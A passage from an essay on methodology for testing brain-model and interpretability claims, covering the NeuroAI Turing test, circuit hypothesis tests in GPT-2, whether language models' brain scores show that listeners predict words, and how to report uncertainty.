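A model can beat every baseline and still have rivals that do just as well. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should be as similar to a brain as one brain is to another. The researcher chooses a measure M of the distance between two sets of responses, and calculates it for every pair of animals and for the model with every animal:

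D(brains) = all M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) with i ≠ j

D(model) = all M(Xₘ, Xᵢ)

Here Xᵢ stands for the responses of animal i and Xₘ for the model's. The model passes if the two sets of distances are statistically indistinguishable and the model's distances are not systematically larger. A model of a whole animal must also match the animal's behaviour. In early 2025, models of monkey inferior temporal cortex reached about 90 per cent of the consistency between animals, as models of mouse visual cortex had. Models of hearing, language and physical understanding fell short of that level.

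A model can pass this test just because the experiment was small. With three monkeys and a symmetric measure, each set contains only three distances. A two-sided rank-sum test on three against three cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so it could never find a difference at the usual threshold. The condition on systematically larger distances helps, but the researcher decides how to judge it. Feather and colleagues reply that the leniency comes from the data, and that researchers can fix it by recording more neurons and showing more stimuli. It would be safer to require evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin stated in advance.

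More data would not prevent ties, however. *Only Brains Align with Brains* compared 47 vision models with fMRI scans of ten people watching short videos. With linear regression, the best models reached or passed the level of agreement between people in almost every region, and several very different models effectively tied. The researchers then measured how well one person's activity in each visual region matched each region in another person's brain, and checked whether a model's layer showed a similar pattern of matches. Models that had tied on the first test differed sharply on this one, and even top-ranked models often failed it. But the two circuits that compute the higher of two firing rates could still tie on such a test, because it also depends only on responses.

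Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, offer an alternative to the claim about language. They suggest that predicting words is just one of many ways to discover useful features of language, and that these features are what match the brain. They compared 97 representations from models trained for various purposes with fMRI scans of five people, who each heard about five hours of stories. Representations that were better for predicting the next word also tended to be better for predicting brain activity, with a correlation of 0.847.

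So far this fits both explanations. But how well a representation predicted brain activity also correlated strongly with how useful it was for reconstructing the other representations, and with how useful it was for reconstructing one from an English-to-German translation system. The second correlation does not show that the listeners were translating into German.

The explanations differ more clearly in what they imply about the layers of a single model. If predicting the next word is what links the model to the brain, the layers that predict best should also fit the brain best, other things being equal. Antonello and Huth measured how much each layer adds to what another explains. In nearly every part of the cortex they examined, the late layers explained less than the middle layers, although the late layers were better at predicting the next word.

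A defender of predictive coding can reply that a brain might guess words without storing its guesses in the format of a network's last layers. That is possible, but it gives up the argument from similarity with which the claim began. The claim now has to include the rival:

Language models learn features that are useful for many language tasks, and these features help predict brain activity. Listeners may also guess the next word, but the models' success at predicting brain activity does not favour that explanation.

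Where both hypotheses exist as working models, a computer can search for stimuli that make them disagree, as researchers have done with handwritten digits.

### 4. Intervene, and say beforehand what should change

A useful intervention starts with a stated claim about what a part does. Hu and colleagues recommend using that claim to predict where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay roughly the same. The last prediction matters because crude damage tends to change everything.

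#### Tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, worked out three strict tests from what an ideal circuit would do:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone and the full model should each do better on about half of the examples. The test tolerates anything between 40 and 60 per cent.
- Independence: once the researcher removes the circuit, the performance of the rest should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
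- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing one from a random path added to it.

They tried the tests on six published circuits, including the one that chooses a name in GPT-2 small.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits compiled from known programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence (induction) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
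| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing a name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The circuits that failed are not arbitrary, because removing any of the four that researchers had discovered did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the network. But Shi's team could delete about 20 per cent of the connections in the name circuit, and about half of those in the year circuit, with little effect on how well each circuit matched the model.

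The equivalence test counts how often the circuit outscores the model and ignores the size of the difference. A circuit that scored 0.001 lower than the model on every example would fail, while one that scored 5 higher on half of them and 5 lower on the other half would pass. Like the NeuroAI Turing test, the equivalence and independence tests treat a failure to find a difference as a pass, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss a real difference.

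The measured damage also depends on the method of removal. When the team replaced activity with that from an altered prompt, knocking out the whole model harmed performance on the name and year tasks less than knocking out the circuit alone. This did not happen when they set the activity to zero.

#### Changing what a model or a listener expects

Researchers can test the claim about language by changing how a model is trained. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compared two-layer GPT networks with fMRI scans, controlling for an untrained network and the length of the stimuli. Both layers of a network trained to predict resembled brain activity. A network trained only by reward was very accurate at its task but showed no significant resemblance. Adding a prediction objective restored the resemblance.

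This is better evidence than a correlation across models that differ in many ways, and it makes the training objective hard to dismiss. But it also fits the rival explanation, because training on prediction may simply teach a network more features than training on reward does. The manipulation also changes only the network, not the listener.

An experimenter can change what listeners expect by telling half of them that a café has tea but no coffee, and the other half that it has coffee but no tea. Everyone then hears the same recording, "So Anna ordered a cup of". If listeners guess the next word, their brain activity just before it should resemble the response to "tea" in one group and to "coffee" in the other. The recording cannot produce this difference, because it is the same for both groups. The groups should not differ in this way at the end of "So Anna sat down on a", where neither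 drink would fit. If they do, the listeners are probably just keeping the drink in mind.

If listeners guess the next word, changing what they expect should change their brain activity before they hear that word, even when the preceding sentence is the same. A language model's brain score cannot show whether this happens.

### 5. State the assumptions, and stress at least one

Lin and Liu base their disclosure rule on economics, where researchers who claim a causal effect normally state the conditions under which their data would reveal it. A paper on interpretability would have to do five things:

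1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that supports any causal claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss what happens to the conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

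For the name circuit, this would mean stating the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway GPT-2 uses for the task, that patching does not open other pathways, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest. Readers would then have known which assumptions to test before Makelov's team showed that a patch can open a new pathway.

Some researchers regard interpretability as engineering and may see no need for a section listing a paper's assumptions. Lin and Liu reply that these researchers can avoid the requirement by not using causal language. They also accept that the section could become boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. A harder problem is that researchers can list only the assumptions they have noticed. For example, few people would have thought to rule out a patch opening up a dormant pathway before anyone had seen it happen. A list still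 helps because critics can see what is missing from it.

Studies of neural activity before a word show the value of testing an assumption. They are evidence that listeners predict the word only if a system that doesn't predict would fail the same test. But neighbouring words carry information about each other, so a listener's response to "Statue of" can carry information about "Liberty" even if the listener isn't thinking ahead.

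Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*. Antonello (2026) explains in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* that they ran the analysis on two systems that cannot predict anything. Both systems, a fixed code for the current word and a representation of only the current sound, showed the supposed signs of prediction.

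Statistically removing the influence of earlier words does not settle whether the brain guesses the next word. *Reassessing prediction in the brain* (2024) removed the influence of the eight previous words, about two seconds of speech, and the signal before the word hardly changed, but the paper still concludes that this signal does not come from the brain activating the word early. Schönmann and colleagues also found that such corrections do not solve the problem.

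Information about a word can predict a listener's brain activity before they hear the word. This does not by itself indicate that the listener is guessing the word, because relations between neighbouring words can produce the same result.

### 6. Test new conditions, seeds and models

The mechanism a network uses may depend on the random numbers its training started from. Researchers can retrain the network from several starting points, paraphrase the prompts, and look for the same mechanism in a larger model. They should say in advance what has to stay the same for their claim to hold. If different attention heads carry out the same algorithm in each network, a claim about the algorithm would still hold, but a claim about particular heads would fail.

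Most laboratories can't afford to retrain a large language model several times, so they often have to rely on small models or saved stages of one training run. Brain studies are usually limited by the number of people. Playing a thousand more sentences to the same five listeners makes the estimates for those five more precise, but reveals little about how much other people differ.

Varying the models has already weakened the claim about language. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes work by Hosseini and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words matched the brain nearly as well as models trained on billions. Further improvements in predicting words did not improve the match. The paper also describes a study by Merlin and Toneva in which some of the match remained after they controlled for how well the model predicted words.

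The strong correlation across 97 representations is compatible with this, because those representations ranged from simple word embeddings to GPT-2. Hadidi and colleagues likewise found a significant correlation only when they included simple embeddings. The objective alone is not sufficient either, since the protein networks Parra tested had learned to fill in missing items and still scored close to zero.

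Across a wide range of language models, those that predict words better also tend to predict brain activity better. In several studies, this relation is weak or absent among the better models.

### 7. Report uncertainty, and word the conclusion to match

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a reporting pipeline for this last stage. Researchers first specify the behaviour they want to explain, the questions an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation they will consider, and a measure D of how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation e is then an average over the questions q:

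L(e) = average of D(the network's true answer to q, the answer that e gives)

Careful researchers report the error of their best explanation, because a high error means that none of the explanations they considered is adequate. They also report how much the result varies between samples, seeds and choices of analysis, which randomised or other controls it beat, and whether the conclusion is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, they report all of them. For a network with two interchangeable pathways, they would report that either pathway is enough and that the data fit both.

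When at least one explanation answers every question correctly, adding questions may rule out some of the explanations that do, but removing questions cannot. Researchers therefore cannot single out one explanation by asking fewer questions, though they can choose questions that suit the one they prefer. According to the paper, readers will at least see which questions the researchers chose.

A low average error can also hide an important failure. If only one question in a hundred concerns an intervention on a backup pathway, an explanation that omits the pathway can have an average error of 0.01. Researchers should report the error on interventions separately.

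The pipeline would be a burden for exploratory work, which the paper exempts. Studies can also omit the notation, provided the researchers could say what they had chosen if asked. People who judge explanations by their usefulness may object to the whole approach, but without a control, a result that looks useful can still be spurious, like the apparent brain activity that an fMRI study found in a dead salmon.

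The claim about language now reads:

Features that language models learn help predict brain activity while people listen to speech. In some recordings, they improve predictions beyond what simpler features achieve, by an amount that depends on the recording and the controls. These results could occur whether or not the brain guesses the next word.

Predictive coding may still be right, as Antonello and Huth emphasise. Separate evidence for it includes the distinctive electrical responses to unexpected words, although these might also arise because unexpected words are harder to fit into the sentence.

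### What passing every step leaves open

If the café experiment succeeded in several languages and laboratories, it would be strong evidence that listeners anticipate words. It would not show which cells form the guess, how they form it, or whether the brain learns from its mistakes as a language model does in training. Listeners might also be anticipating the drink rather than the word "tea". An experimenter could check this by teaching listeners that one speaker always calls the same piece of furniture a "sofa" and another always calls it a "couch". However, no finite set of tests can rule out explanations that nobody has proposed.

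A claim can fail a step and still be true. Jia counts a model as aligned with the brain only if it passes every test, so the chance of missing a true effect grows with each added test. If four independent tests each detect a real effect 80 per cent of the time, the effect will pass all four only 41 per cent of the time. Researchers who use the whole procedure need larger studies, or should report which steps a claim has passed instead of a single verdict.

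### Do researchers follow such rules?

The little evidence available suggests that researchers follow some safeguards more than others. On a strict count in Lin and Liu's larger audit, all six papers on sparse autoencoders used a validation score in place of identification assumptions, but only two of the seven on activation patching did. Lin and Liu suggest that published warnings about misleading patches had made researchers who use patching more careful. In neuroscience, Feather and colleagues complain that papers often leave comparisons between brains to the supplement. But nearly all the other language studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed had avoided shuffling their data.

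None of these figures shows whether following the rules leads to better conclusions. Registered reports in psychology offer some indirect evidence. Journals accept these studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44 per cent of registered reports supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96 per cent of ordinary papers. Some of that gap may be because researchers choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt.
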